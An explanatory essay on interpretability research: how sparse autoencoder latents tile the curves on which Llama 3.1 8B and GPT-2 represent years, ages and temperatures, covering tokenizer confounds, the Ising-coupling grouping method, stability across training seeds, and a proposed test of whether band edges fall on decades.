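GPT-2's tokenizer encodes each year of the twentieth century as one token, while Llama 3.1 8B's splits every four-digit year into two. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues examined how sparse autoencoders represent years, ages, temperatures and several other quantities in the Llama model. For years, they found some latents that respond to the final digit and others that represent the decade. The tokenizer also splits years between the decade and the final digit, so these latents may reflect the curve along which the model represents years, or only the way years are tokenized.

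### One prompt for each value

The researchers put each value into a fixed sentence and recorded the activation vector at the sentence's last token in layer 19 of 32.

| Quantity | Prompts | Template | Shape of the curve | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 199 | The date is (year) | Helix | Final digit of the year |
| Ages | 99 | They are (age) years old. | Line | Full stop |
| Temperatures | 150 | Today it's (number) degrees Fahrenheit outside | Line | "outside" |
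| Weekdays | 420 | It's (time) on (day) | Circle | Name of the day |

The templates and Llama's tokenizer explain the last column. A year prompt ends with part of the year, while an age or temperature prompt ends with the same token whatever the number. Any information about the number at the last token of an age or temperature prompt must therefore have come from earlier in the sentence through the attention layers.

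The paper's list of prompts gives the number of years, 199, but not the first or last one. If the years are consecutive, they cover about twenty decades. Each weekday appears with 60 different times, but the curves for years, ages and temperatures each depend on a single sentence in which only the number changes.

### Twenty-five dictionaries of five designs

Bhalla and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and list 25 of the dictionaries. The designs use different rules for which latents stay active on a token.

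| Design | Latents that stay active | Dictionaries listed | Variance explained above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All with a positive activation, under an L1 penalty | 5 | 2 |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | 5 | 3 |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of tokens, k per token on average | 4 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each latent | 6 | 4 |
| Matryoshka | As in BatchTopK, but nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the vector alone | 5 | 4 |

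Variance explained is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activation vectors. The researchers analysed only the 16 dictionaries that scored above 0.85. The other nine scored between 0.841 and 0.849, so the cut-off did little to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Among the standard dictionaries with 65,536 latents, the one with the strongest sparsity penalty has the highest score, 0.961, which looks wrong because a stronger penalty should make reconstruction worse.

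A dictionary could score above 0.85 and still represent years badly, because the score covers all kinds of text and years are rare. Even where the text contains a year, the difference between 1987 and 1988 is probably a small part of the activation vector.

The design also affects how sharp an edge looks in a tuning curve. In the earlier example of a hundred years on a circle, suppose a latent points at 1950 and has a threshold of 0.9. With the ReLU rule, which subtracts the threshold, the latent's activation fades to 0.005 by 1957. A JumpReLU latent keeps its full activation wherever it exceeds the threshold, so it is still at 0.905 in 1957 and drops to zero in 1958. The JumpReLU curve appears to have a sharp boundary, even though the years are evenly spaced on the same circle in both cases.

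### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents represents every point, and their decoder directions work like coordinate axes. In shattering, each latent is active on its own stretch of the curve, and the stretches overlap little. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

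The ten latents for ten separate decades in the earlier TopK example are a case of shattering. A case of dilution would be 34 latents covering the same hundred years, each active for 30 years, with centres about three years apart. Each year would activate about ten latents, and neighbouring years would share most of them.

Compact capture needs as many latents as the curve has dimensions, counting the flat space it occupies, so a circle needs two and a simple helix three. The researchers prove that a dictionary with accurate reconstruction captures a curve compactly if a group of k latents spans its k dimensions and

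μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

Here μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. The limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a helix. Large dictionaries are unlikely to meet this condition, because they contain groups of similar latents. In the Mistral 7B dictionaries, Engels and colleagues found many pairs with a similarity above 0.5. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder in place of the trained one.

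To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was a sum of points on a few shapes. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents with k from 3 to 25. Small values of k led to shattering, large values led to dilution, and intermediate values gave the best compact capture.

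The latents formed the cleanest groups, one per shape, at middle values of k, from about 8 to 16. A plausible explanation is that the test data combined four shapes at a time, and the shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four compactly would take ten or eleven active latents. Nobody knows how many curves combine in one of Llama's activation vectors, so this calculation cannot give the right k for a real dictionary.

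### Why the researchers place Llama's dictionaries in dilution

For each of Llama's curves, the researchers selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variation, and measured how well the selected latents rebuilt the curve. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve spans, then levelled off. If a dictionary had captured a helix compactly, the first three latents would have rebuilt it almost completely. Each latent rebuilt a short piece of the curve, and the pieces together approximated it with straight segments.

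The published result averages over all the curves and designs, with no separate figure for years. The comparison also depends on how many dimensions a curve has. A simple helix has three, but the number helix in GPT-J needed nine coordinates. If the year curve also has extra circles, a dictionary would need more than three latents even to capture it compactly.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post that accompanies the paper, illustrates dilution with temperature. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as responding to extreme heat, is active at the other. The case for dilution depends on further latents that cover parts of the same range. A latent's activation can't be negative, so even a straight line through the centre of the data needs two latents that point in opposite directions, one for cold and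 one for heat.

Of the three quantities, the paper describes tuning curves in detail only for years. For ages, it gives the shape of the curve but no bands for individual latents.

### The final digit and the decade of 1987

For each dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the ten strongest latents across the 199 years. In most dictionaries, some latents were active on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. The activations changed smoothly along the curve of years, and several latents covered overlapping ranges.

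The two kinds of latent can identify a year together. Suppose that one latent is active on years ending in 7 and another on the 1980s. About twenty of the 199 years end in 7, and only one of those is in the 1980s. The reconstruction of 1987 would be

x̂(1987) = c + f₁ d(1980s) + f₂ d(ends in 7)

Starting from 1987, replacing the direction for the 1980s with the one for the 1990s gives 1997, and replacing the direction for the final digit 7 with the one for 8 gives 1988. About thirty latents would cover all the years, ten for the final digits and twenty for the decades. Each plot shows only ten latents, so it can include only part of such a code.

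The decade latents don't need exact edges for this to work. Suppose each one's activation is 1 in the middle of its decade and falls linearly to 0 ten years away on either side. For 1987, the 1980s latent, centred on 1984.5, has an activation of 0.75, and the 1990s latent, centred on 1994.5, has an activation of 0.25. The average of the two centres, weighted by activation, is 1987. If the activations were 0.65 and 0.35 instead, the average would be 1988, but the final-digit latent would still pick out 1987. The years ending in 7 are ten years apart, so the estimate from the decade latents can be wrong by almost five years without causing a mistake.

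A helix could produce final-digit latents without relying on the tokenizer. If the helix of years makes one turn per decade, 1977, 1987 and 1997 lie directly above one another, and 1986 and 1988 lie 36 degrees to either side. If a latent points at the position of 1987 on the circle, which again has a radius of one, its dot product with a year's position is 1 for years ending in 7, 0.81 for years ending in 6 or 8, and 0.31 for years ending in 5 or 9. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent is active only on years ending in 7. With a threshold of 0.5, it is also active on years ending in 6 and 8, at about 60% of its peak, so its tuning curve is a row of equal humps ten years apart.

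### The token at the end of the year

A simpler explanation is the tokenizer. Llama 3 splits numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) report in *Date Fragments* that Llama 3 splits the date 10271606 into "102", "716" and "06".

The 199 prompts therefore end in only ten different tokens, and the activation vector for 1987 is the vector at "7". A latent that is active on every year ending in 7 may be detecting the token "7", and would then also be active on "Chapter 7" and on the last token of 2647. Varying only the year in one sentence cannot distinguish such a latent from one that represents the final digit of a year. This is an inference from the tokenizer; Bhalla and colleagues do not report it.

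The decade latents may also be responding to a token rather than to the year. All the years from 1980 to 1989 share the token "198", and an attention head can copy information about that token to the next one. A latent that responds only to the copied information would have a flat tuning curve from 1980 to 1989, with a sharp drop at both ends. If the latent instead responds to a position on a curve that represents years, its activation could peak in the mid-1980s and extend to 1978 or 1992. The smooth, overlapping tuning curves in the paper are some evidence for the second explanation, but some latents could still be responding to the copied information.

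There is also evidence that models represent more than the final token of a number. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik and colleagues) found that the vector at a number's last token almost always contains the three-digit token before it. GPT-2 has a latent that responds mostly to start years ending in 1, and GPT-J places numbers on a circle with a period of 10, but both models read these numbers as single tokens.

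Similar results exist for words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split words that normally have a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". It then read the activation vector at the last piece with the logit lens, which finds the vocabulary entry that best matches a vector, and found that the model gave "ts" a representation similar to that of the whole word. Bhatia and colleagues trained linear probes on four Qwen2.5 models to tell whether two differently written dates were the same. In their tests, larger models combined the fragments of a date in earlier layers. Qwen2.5's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so the layer may differ in Llama.

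By layer 19, then, the vector at "7" probably represents the whole year. But it can also encode the token "7" itself, and a latent may respond to either. The age and temperature prompts avoid this problem because their last token never changes. Ages from 1 to 99 also take a single token each. Bhalla and colleagues describe the curves for ages and temperatures as lines, and only years, where the prompt ends on a digit, gave a helix. The period of ten could therefore come from the token, but it is also possible that Llama keeps only a rough age once the sentence is complete, because an exact age is no longer needed.

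Three-digit years would directly test whether a latent responds to years ending in 7 or only to the token "7", because Llama reads 987 as one token. A latent for years ending in 7 should respond to "The date is 987" and to other three-digit years ending in 7, but a detector for the token "7" should not. Another test is to put the same word, such as "and", after every year and record the activations there. Final-digit latents that remained active at "and" could not be responding to the identity of the current token.

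Bhalla and colleagues also intervened on the model to test whether the curves affect its output, but their method can test only whether the model uses a year's general position in time, not its final digit. They reduced the activations to enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, divided the years into 5 to 10 bins of equal width, and moved the activation vector along straight lines between the average positions of neighbouring bins. With 199 consecutive years, each bin would cover roughly 20 to 40 years and include every final digit about equally often, so averaging removes most of the information about the final digit.

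The test for years is harder to interpret because of the output tokens it used. After the prompt "-01-01, which year is it?", the researchers tracked the probabilities of "17", "18", "19", "20" and "21", but Llama would normally begin an answer such as 1987 with the token "198" rather than "19". The tests for temperature and age do not have this problem because they used words such as "freezing" and "elderly".

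### Grouping latents by co-activation

If a curve is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to group them. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because latents that capture a curve compactly may point at right angles to each other, and latents that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions.

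They propose to look instead at which latents are active together. Simple counts of co-activation can mislead, since a latent that is active on almost every token will coincide with everything, and two latents can coincide because a topic brings both concepts into the same text. The researchers therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores the size of each activation and sets sₐ to +1 if latent a is active on a token and to −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents is

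p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ab sₐ s_b + Σ hₐ sₐ )

The first sum covers all pairs of latents and the second all single latents. The number hₐ reflects how often latent a is active in general. The coupling J_ab measures the direct link between latents a and b when the states of all the others are fixed. The odds that a is active are then exp(4J_ab) times as high when b is active as when it is not, so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.4. If the coupling is zero, b gives no further information about a once the states of the others are known.

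The researchers choose the couplings that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then group strongly coupled latents with the Louvain community detection algorithm. The grouping uses the size of each coupling and ignores its sign, because latents that exclude each other may belong to the same curve just as much as latents that are active together. The researchers also apply PCA to each group's activations and check that a few components explain most of the variation.

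The signs of the couplings give a more exact definition of the three outcomes. For a group G of n latents, the signed cohesion is

ρ(G) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sign(J_ab)

which is the average sign over all pairs. In compact capture, the group is about as large as the number of dimensions and ρ is close to 1, since the latents are active together. In shattering, the group is much larger and ρ is close to −1, because the latents exclude one another. In dilution, the group is also large, but the signs are mixed and ρ is closer to 0. The boundary between "close" and "mixed" is a threshold that the researchers leave open.

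The thirty latents above form two separate codes, ten latents for final digits and twenty for decades. Each code divides the years cleanly, but the definition has no category for the combined set. A year has only one final digit and one decade, so 235 of the 435 pairs of latents are mutually exclusive. The other 200 pairs combine a final digit with a decade. A year's final digit is almost unrelated to its decade, so these couplings would be near zero. If they count as zero, ρ is −0.54, and the set would be classed as shattering under a threshold of 0.5 and dilution under a threshold of 0.6.

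### Five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures: decoder similarity, the correlation of activations, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents are active together than chance predicts), and the probability that one latent is active when the other is. They used the known values to select three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should be high for the 9 pairs of latents for the same quantity and low for the 27 pairs for different quantities.

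The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of activation separated the groups most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them. Although the test was small, it gives good reason to distrust decoder similarity in Llama. It gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler.

The small groups also put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Engels and colleagues linked each latent to its nearest neighbours, so latents on opposite sides of a circle could end up in one cluster through the ones between them. Three latents chosen from a whole temperature scale may lie far apart, with none between to link them. A test with all the latents for each quantity would be fairer to decoder similarity.

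In another comparison, the researchers tried to recover the shapes for weekdays and colours from three latents each. Projecting the model's activation vectors onto the space spanned by the three decoder directions worked better than using the latents' activations or the partial reconstructions. The projection omits the thresholds that create the bands, so it keeps differences between values on which a latent is inactive, and the curve is easier to see.

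### Years in the unsupervised search

The researchers then applied the full method to one BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and a k of 64, without specifying which quantities to look for. The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups of latents. It also found an unexpected group representing the degree of measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. The recovered quantities the researchers name do not include years, ages or weekdays.

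The rarity of year latents may be part of the reason. Neuronpedia lists a Llama latent for "references to years and periods of time" that is active on 0.008% of tokens, or one in 12,500. Two unrelated latents this rare would be active together on only one token in 156 million, so finding no overlap between two year latents in ten million tokens of ordinary text is almost no evidence that they exclude each other. The method would have to detect the link in some other way, for instance through a more general latent that is active on all years. Temperatures may be easier because the latents for cold and heat also respond to words about weather.

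Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that latents responding to several things make the co-activation pattern less clear, and that the groups can be only as good as the dictionary's division of the curve. They call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire says it is developing new designs to find such curves directly.

### Neuronpedia's labels for year latents

Neuronpedia's public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B are the Llama Scope set, which OpenMOSS trained on text other than the Pile. Their latents are therefore not the ones in the paper, but their labels show how much a reader can learn about a band without running a sweep.

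Few labels include a range of years. Neuronpedia labels a latent at layer 8 "numeric values associated with years" and one at layer 13 "numeric representations of years". The labels at layers 25 and 27 refer to specific years and dates but don't specify which ones. A latent at layer 17 is labeled "references to time periods, particularly in years", but the next tokens it promotes, listed on its page, include "-old" and "ago". It probably responds to lengths of time, as in "five years ago", not to calendar years.

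The exception among these Llama latents is one at layer 15, which has labels from different language models on Neuronpedia. One label is "numerical values representing years". Another gives the 1900s and 2000s, particularly the middle and end of the twentieth century. That range could come from the latent or from the texts, since recent years are more common in any set of examples. None of these labels mentions a final digit, although a latent that responds to "7" at the end of a year might easily be labeled "years".

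The labels for GPT-2 are more informative. Neuronpedia describes one latent as responding to specific years in the 1800s, and the next tokens this latent promotes include 1850, 1860, 1861, 1862 and 1865. According to Neuronpedia, a latent for the early twentieth century promotes 1903, 1905 to 1910, 1912 and 1934. GPT-2 latents can promote these years because each one is a single token. Llama has no token for a four-digit year, so a latent there could at most promote a piece such as "190".

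Even in GPT-2, a latent may respond to a limited range of years when its label doesn't mention one. Neuronpedia labels one latent "dates or time periods" and "specific years, particularly those related to significant events or articles", but the strongest examples on its page are 1985, 1979, 1973 and 1980, all within 13 years. Another latent is labeled both "years or decades" and "references to the decade of the 1980s", and the tokens it promotes include "80" and "70". Finding where either latent's range ends would require testing it across a sweep of years.

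## Do the edges of the bands follow anything in the model?

A sweep shows where a band begins and ends, but not why. If a latent is active from 1960 to 1971, the edge at 1960 may come from the digits of the year, from the curve on which the model places years, from how often each year occurs in text, or just from how one dictionary happened to divide that curve. Several of these causes can affect the same latent, but they lead to different patterns of edges across many latents.

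### Four explanations and their predictions

If latents respond to digits or tokens, their edges should fall where the digits or tokens change, which means at 10 and 100 for integers and at the starts of decades and centuries for years. These edges should stay in place in a new dictionary trained on the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, edges on decades would be unsurprising because all the years of the 1980s begin with the token "198". GPT-2 reads each year of the twentieth century as one token, so edges on decades there would need another cause. Its greater-than latent for start years 6 to 14 covers both sides of 10, which is weak evidence against the digit explanation.

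A dictionary may instead divide the model's curve into pieces of similar length. Each band would then cover fewer numbers where neighboring numbers are farther apart on the curve, and edges would fall on round numbers only by chance.

Frequency in text should give common values narrower bands, because the training loss adds up the errors on every token. Michaud and colleagues modelled how a dictionary divides its latents among features of different frequency. Their total loss is

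loss = p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and L(n) is the loss that remains with n latents. If L(n) falls in proportion to n^−β, the loss is lowest when

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1 + β))

The model describes separate features, but it also applies to years if each decade counts as a feature. Suppose text mentions the 1990s sixteen times as often as the 1900s. With β = 1, the 1990s get four times as many latents, so their bands are about a quarter as wide. With β = 0.05, roughly the value Michaud and colleagues measured on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, the 1990s get 14 times as many. The right β for real years is unknown.

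The remaining possibility is that the edges depend only on the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different tilings can represent the same curve equally well, so two training runs may produce different tilings. The edges would then move with the dictionary's size and design, and with the random seed used in training.

The width of the bands alone cannot settle the matter, as GPT-2's broader bands for older years have already shown.

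### Integers from 1 to 1,000

The explanations can also predict the same edge. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, six bands of equal length each cover a factor of 3.16, so their edges are at 3.2, 10, 32, 100 and 316. The edges at 10 and 100 are exactly where the number of digits changes. Five equal bands each cover a factor of 3.98, and their edges are at 4, 16, 63 and 251, all well away from 10 and 100.

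The n^−0.77 rule that Cacioli found for integers in web text allows a similar calculation for frequency. If each band covers an equal share of all occurrences of numbers up to 1,000 (a β of zero), the edges are as follows.

| Rule | Edges with six bands | Edges with five bands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 10, 100 | 10, 100 |
| Equal length on a logarithmic curve | 3.2, 10, 32, 100, 316 | 4, 16, 63, 251 |
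| Equal share of occurrences in text | 6, 31, 100, 248, 527 | 9, 52, 176, 458 |

With six bands, all three rules put an edge at 100. With five, the frequency rule puts an edge between 9 and 10, where the number of digits changes, but the logarithmic rule doesn't. Finding edges at 10 and 100 in a single dictionary therefore doesn't show that its latents respond to the number of digits.

Dictionaries of several sizes would give better evidence, because edges that come from digits stay at 10 and 100 however many bands there are, while equal bands on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 have edges at both values only if the number of bands is a multiple of three. The edges of equal bands also depend on where the range ends. On a logarithmic curve from 1 to 2,000, six equal bands have edges at 3.5, 13, 45, 159 and 563.

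The calculation assumes that bands meet without overlapping, so it is simpler than any real dictionary. Real models may also combine the explanations, as Cacioli's results for size and digit count suggest.

### Toy circles with 4, 8 and 24 latents

An artificial circle has no digits, decades or text, so any edges on it must come from the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one, using dictionary sizes including 4, 8 and 24 latents. The decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent was active on one arc. Larger dictionaries had shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss, which stopped falling only after the dictionary reached dozens of latents.

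If the circle held a hundred years and the arcs did not overlap, 4 latents would each cover 25 years, 8 would each cover 12 or 13, and 24 would each cover about four. A reader who inspected only the largest dictionary might conclude that the model has a concept for 1961 to 1964. Each latent would indeed respond only to the years in its band, but the edges of the bands would depend on the number of latents and on how training began.

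The result changed when Michaud and colleagues also varied the distance from the centre, drawing points at distances between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is four for a circle. They think the dictionaries had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU autoencoders.

They do not explain why, but the threshold is probably responsible. In the earlier example, a latent that points at 1950 with a threshold of 0.9 is active on 15 years when the activation vector has length 1. At length 2 it would be active on 35 years, and at length 0.5 on none, so a narrow latent works properly at only one length. Four latents without thresholds can reconstruct the vector at any length, and each is active on half of the circle, or about 50 years. The circle doesn't determine which way these four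 latents point, though, so the edges of their bands could still fall on any years.

Michaud and colleagues consider the varying distance more realistic, because the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models also varied in intensity. If they are right, a dictionary should have only about four latents for a circle of years. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the calendar study had many more, including latents for single years. One reason may be that the year curve bends through more than two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility for manifolds in general, calling the bends "ripples", and are unsure how they would affect the number of latents. Another reason may be that the lengths of real year vectors vary by less than the factor of four in the toy data.

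Michaud and colleagues also found some odd latents for digits in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. In a few of these dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents that they examined, every one of those neighbours was dead, meaning it was never active across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the remaining latents were active on single digits or single letters.

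They have no explanation, but wonder whether the dictionary at some point began to tile a manifold and then lost one latent from each close pair, because fewer active latents lower the loss. If so, the surviving latent may have taken over its neighbour's range, and its edges would depend partly on which of the two survived.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Comparing dictionaries trained on the same model can test the dictionary explanation. Bhalla and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B with optimal transport, which matches the items in two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. They compared latents in three ways: by decoder direction, by activations on random text, and by activations on points from one manifold.

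Agreement was weak for decoder directions and slightly better for activations on random text, though there was still no clear alignment. It was strong on the points from a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that dictionaries share the geometry of the manifold but not the individual latents.

This is good evidence that different dictionaries describe the same curve, but weaker evidence about where the bands' edges fall. Two dictionaries may count as similar even if their bands have the same width but one set starts three years later, because both keep neighbouring years together. The strong agreement could also mean that the bands are similar, since the comparison used the latents' activations on the manifold. Or it could come mostly from latents that are inactive on every point of the manifold, which match perfectly and are probably the great majority in a dictionary of 32,768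 latents. The published results are plots without numbers, and the dictionaries differ in size and design, so the results don't show the effect of the seed alone.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested how the design of a dictionary affects the boundaries between latents. They sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that contains the weekday circle and recorded which latent was most active at each point. The latents separated the days in all the designs, but the boundaries between them had different shapes. TopK dictionaries divided the space by angle, while those with an L1 penalty divided it more by straight cuts. This makes little difference for weekdays, which have gaps between them, but for years it would probably change which years a boundary falls between.

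### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, isolated the effect of the seed by training 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, where Engels and colleagues had found the circle of years. All were trained on the same data in the same order. A latent counted as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

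The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were much more consistent, with 76 to 81% of latents stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the TopK dictionaries were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

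The individual unstable latents differed between dictionaries, but as a group they occupied much the same directions in every one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was partly recovered.

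This resembles a circle of years, where many latents also share one plane. But several of the 20 artificial features could be active at once, whereas a token usually refers to only one year, so the 25% rate does not apply to years.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that points the other way. They trained TopK dictionaries with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and measured how close each latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded latents reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions. Latents that tile a curve have close neighbours, so by this measure year latents should be fairly stable. Stability also fell as k, the number of latents active on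 each token, increased, from 64% of latents at a k of 64 to 56% at 128 and 3% at 256.

Neither study gives a rate for year latents, and the cut-off of 0.7 is as lenient here as it was in the comparison by Leask and colleagues. If ten latents divided a circle of a hundred years into equal bands, and training with a second seed moved every edge by five years, or half a band, all ten latents would still count as stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.95.

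Lim and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also comparing activations. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent's second-best match had almost no correlation with it. The matched latents were therefore active on much the same tokens, but their ranges could still differ slightly. Two copies of the 15-year latent in the earlier example, centred two years apart, would have a correlation of about 0.92 if all years were equally common and the latents were inactive on other text. A shift of that size could move an edge from 1960 to 1962, so that it no longer fell at the start of a decade.

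Decoder directions can be even less informative than this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, even if both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. For comparing bands, a better measure is the overlap of the activations h:

overlap(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

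E stands for the average over text. The measure is 1 if the activations of two latents are always proportional and 0 if the two latents are never active together.

It could also show whether a larger dictionary keeps the edges of a smaller one, which the calendar study left open. Suppose a broad latent has the same activation on every year from 1940 to 1959, and all these years are equally common. If a larger dictionary splits it into one latent for the 1940s and one for the 1950s, each has an overlap of 0.71 with the broad latent. A latent that crosses the old edge and covers 1955 to 1964 would have an overlap of 0.35. Real tuning curves are not flat, so the values would differ somewhat, but a latent that crosses the old edge should still have a clearly lower overlap.

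The amount of training data also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents had a close counterpart after 5 million tokens and 29% had one after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to those of the large run at both points. The comparison covered encoder directions as well as decoder directions, and the encoder sets the edges of a band. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well and still divide the years differently.

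### Counting edges that fall on decades

A researcher could test whether edges follow decades in GPT-2, where the tokenizer does not separate one decade from the next. They would put each year from 1900 to 1999 into many different sentences, average each latent's activations for each year, and record the first year of each latent's band. They would then count how many bands begin in a year that ends in 0, leaving out latents that respond to the final digit.

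The count needs a chance baseline. Ten of the hundred years start a decade, so ten edges placed at random should hit a decade start once on average. The probability of at least six hits is the sum

P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10

which is about 0.00015. Three or more hits would happen by chance 7% of the time, and four or more about 1.3% of the time.

The researcher also has to fix the definition of a hit and the threshold above which a latent counts as active before looking at the data. Counting an edge as a hit if it lies within one year of a decade start would raise the chance of each hit from 10% to 30%, and the probability of six or more hits from 0.00015 to 0.047.

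A more serious problem is that the edges of a tiling are not independent. If ten latents each cover ten years and together cover the century, their edges are ten years apart, so either all ten fall on decade starts or none do. The formula above gives a probability of one in ten billion for ten hits, but the real probability is one in ten, because there are ten possible positions for the whole set of bands.

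Shifting all the edges together when calculating the baseline fixes this, because it keeps the distances between them the same. Since there are only ten different shifts, one dictionary can't give strong evidence under this baseline, but several dictionaries with independent seeds can. The probability that three such dictionaries would all have their edges on decade starts would be one in a thousand.

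The shape of the curve also puts some edges on decade starts. On the logarithmic scale that Modell and colleagues fitted to GPT-2's years, ten bands of equal length would begin in 1900, 1920, 1936, 1950, 1961, 1971, 1979, 1985, 1991 and 1996. Leaving out 1900, the start of the range, two of the nine edges are decade starts, although the calculation does not involve decades. Nine random edges would include at least two decade starts 23% of the time. A convincing result would need more decade starts than the curve alone produces.

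Even a clear excess of hits would have more than one explanation, since a dictionary might place edges beside round years only because those years are common in text. Training it on text that mentions every year equally often would help here too, because edges that come from frequency should then move, unlike edges that come from the model's own representation of decades.

A brief search found no published test of this kind. The calendar study's plots of year latents and Bhalla and colleagues' tuning curves for Llama 3.1 8B contain some of the information needed, but neither study counts the edges or compares them with a baseline.
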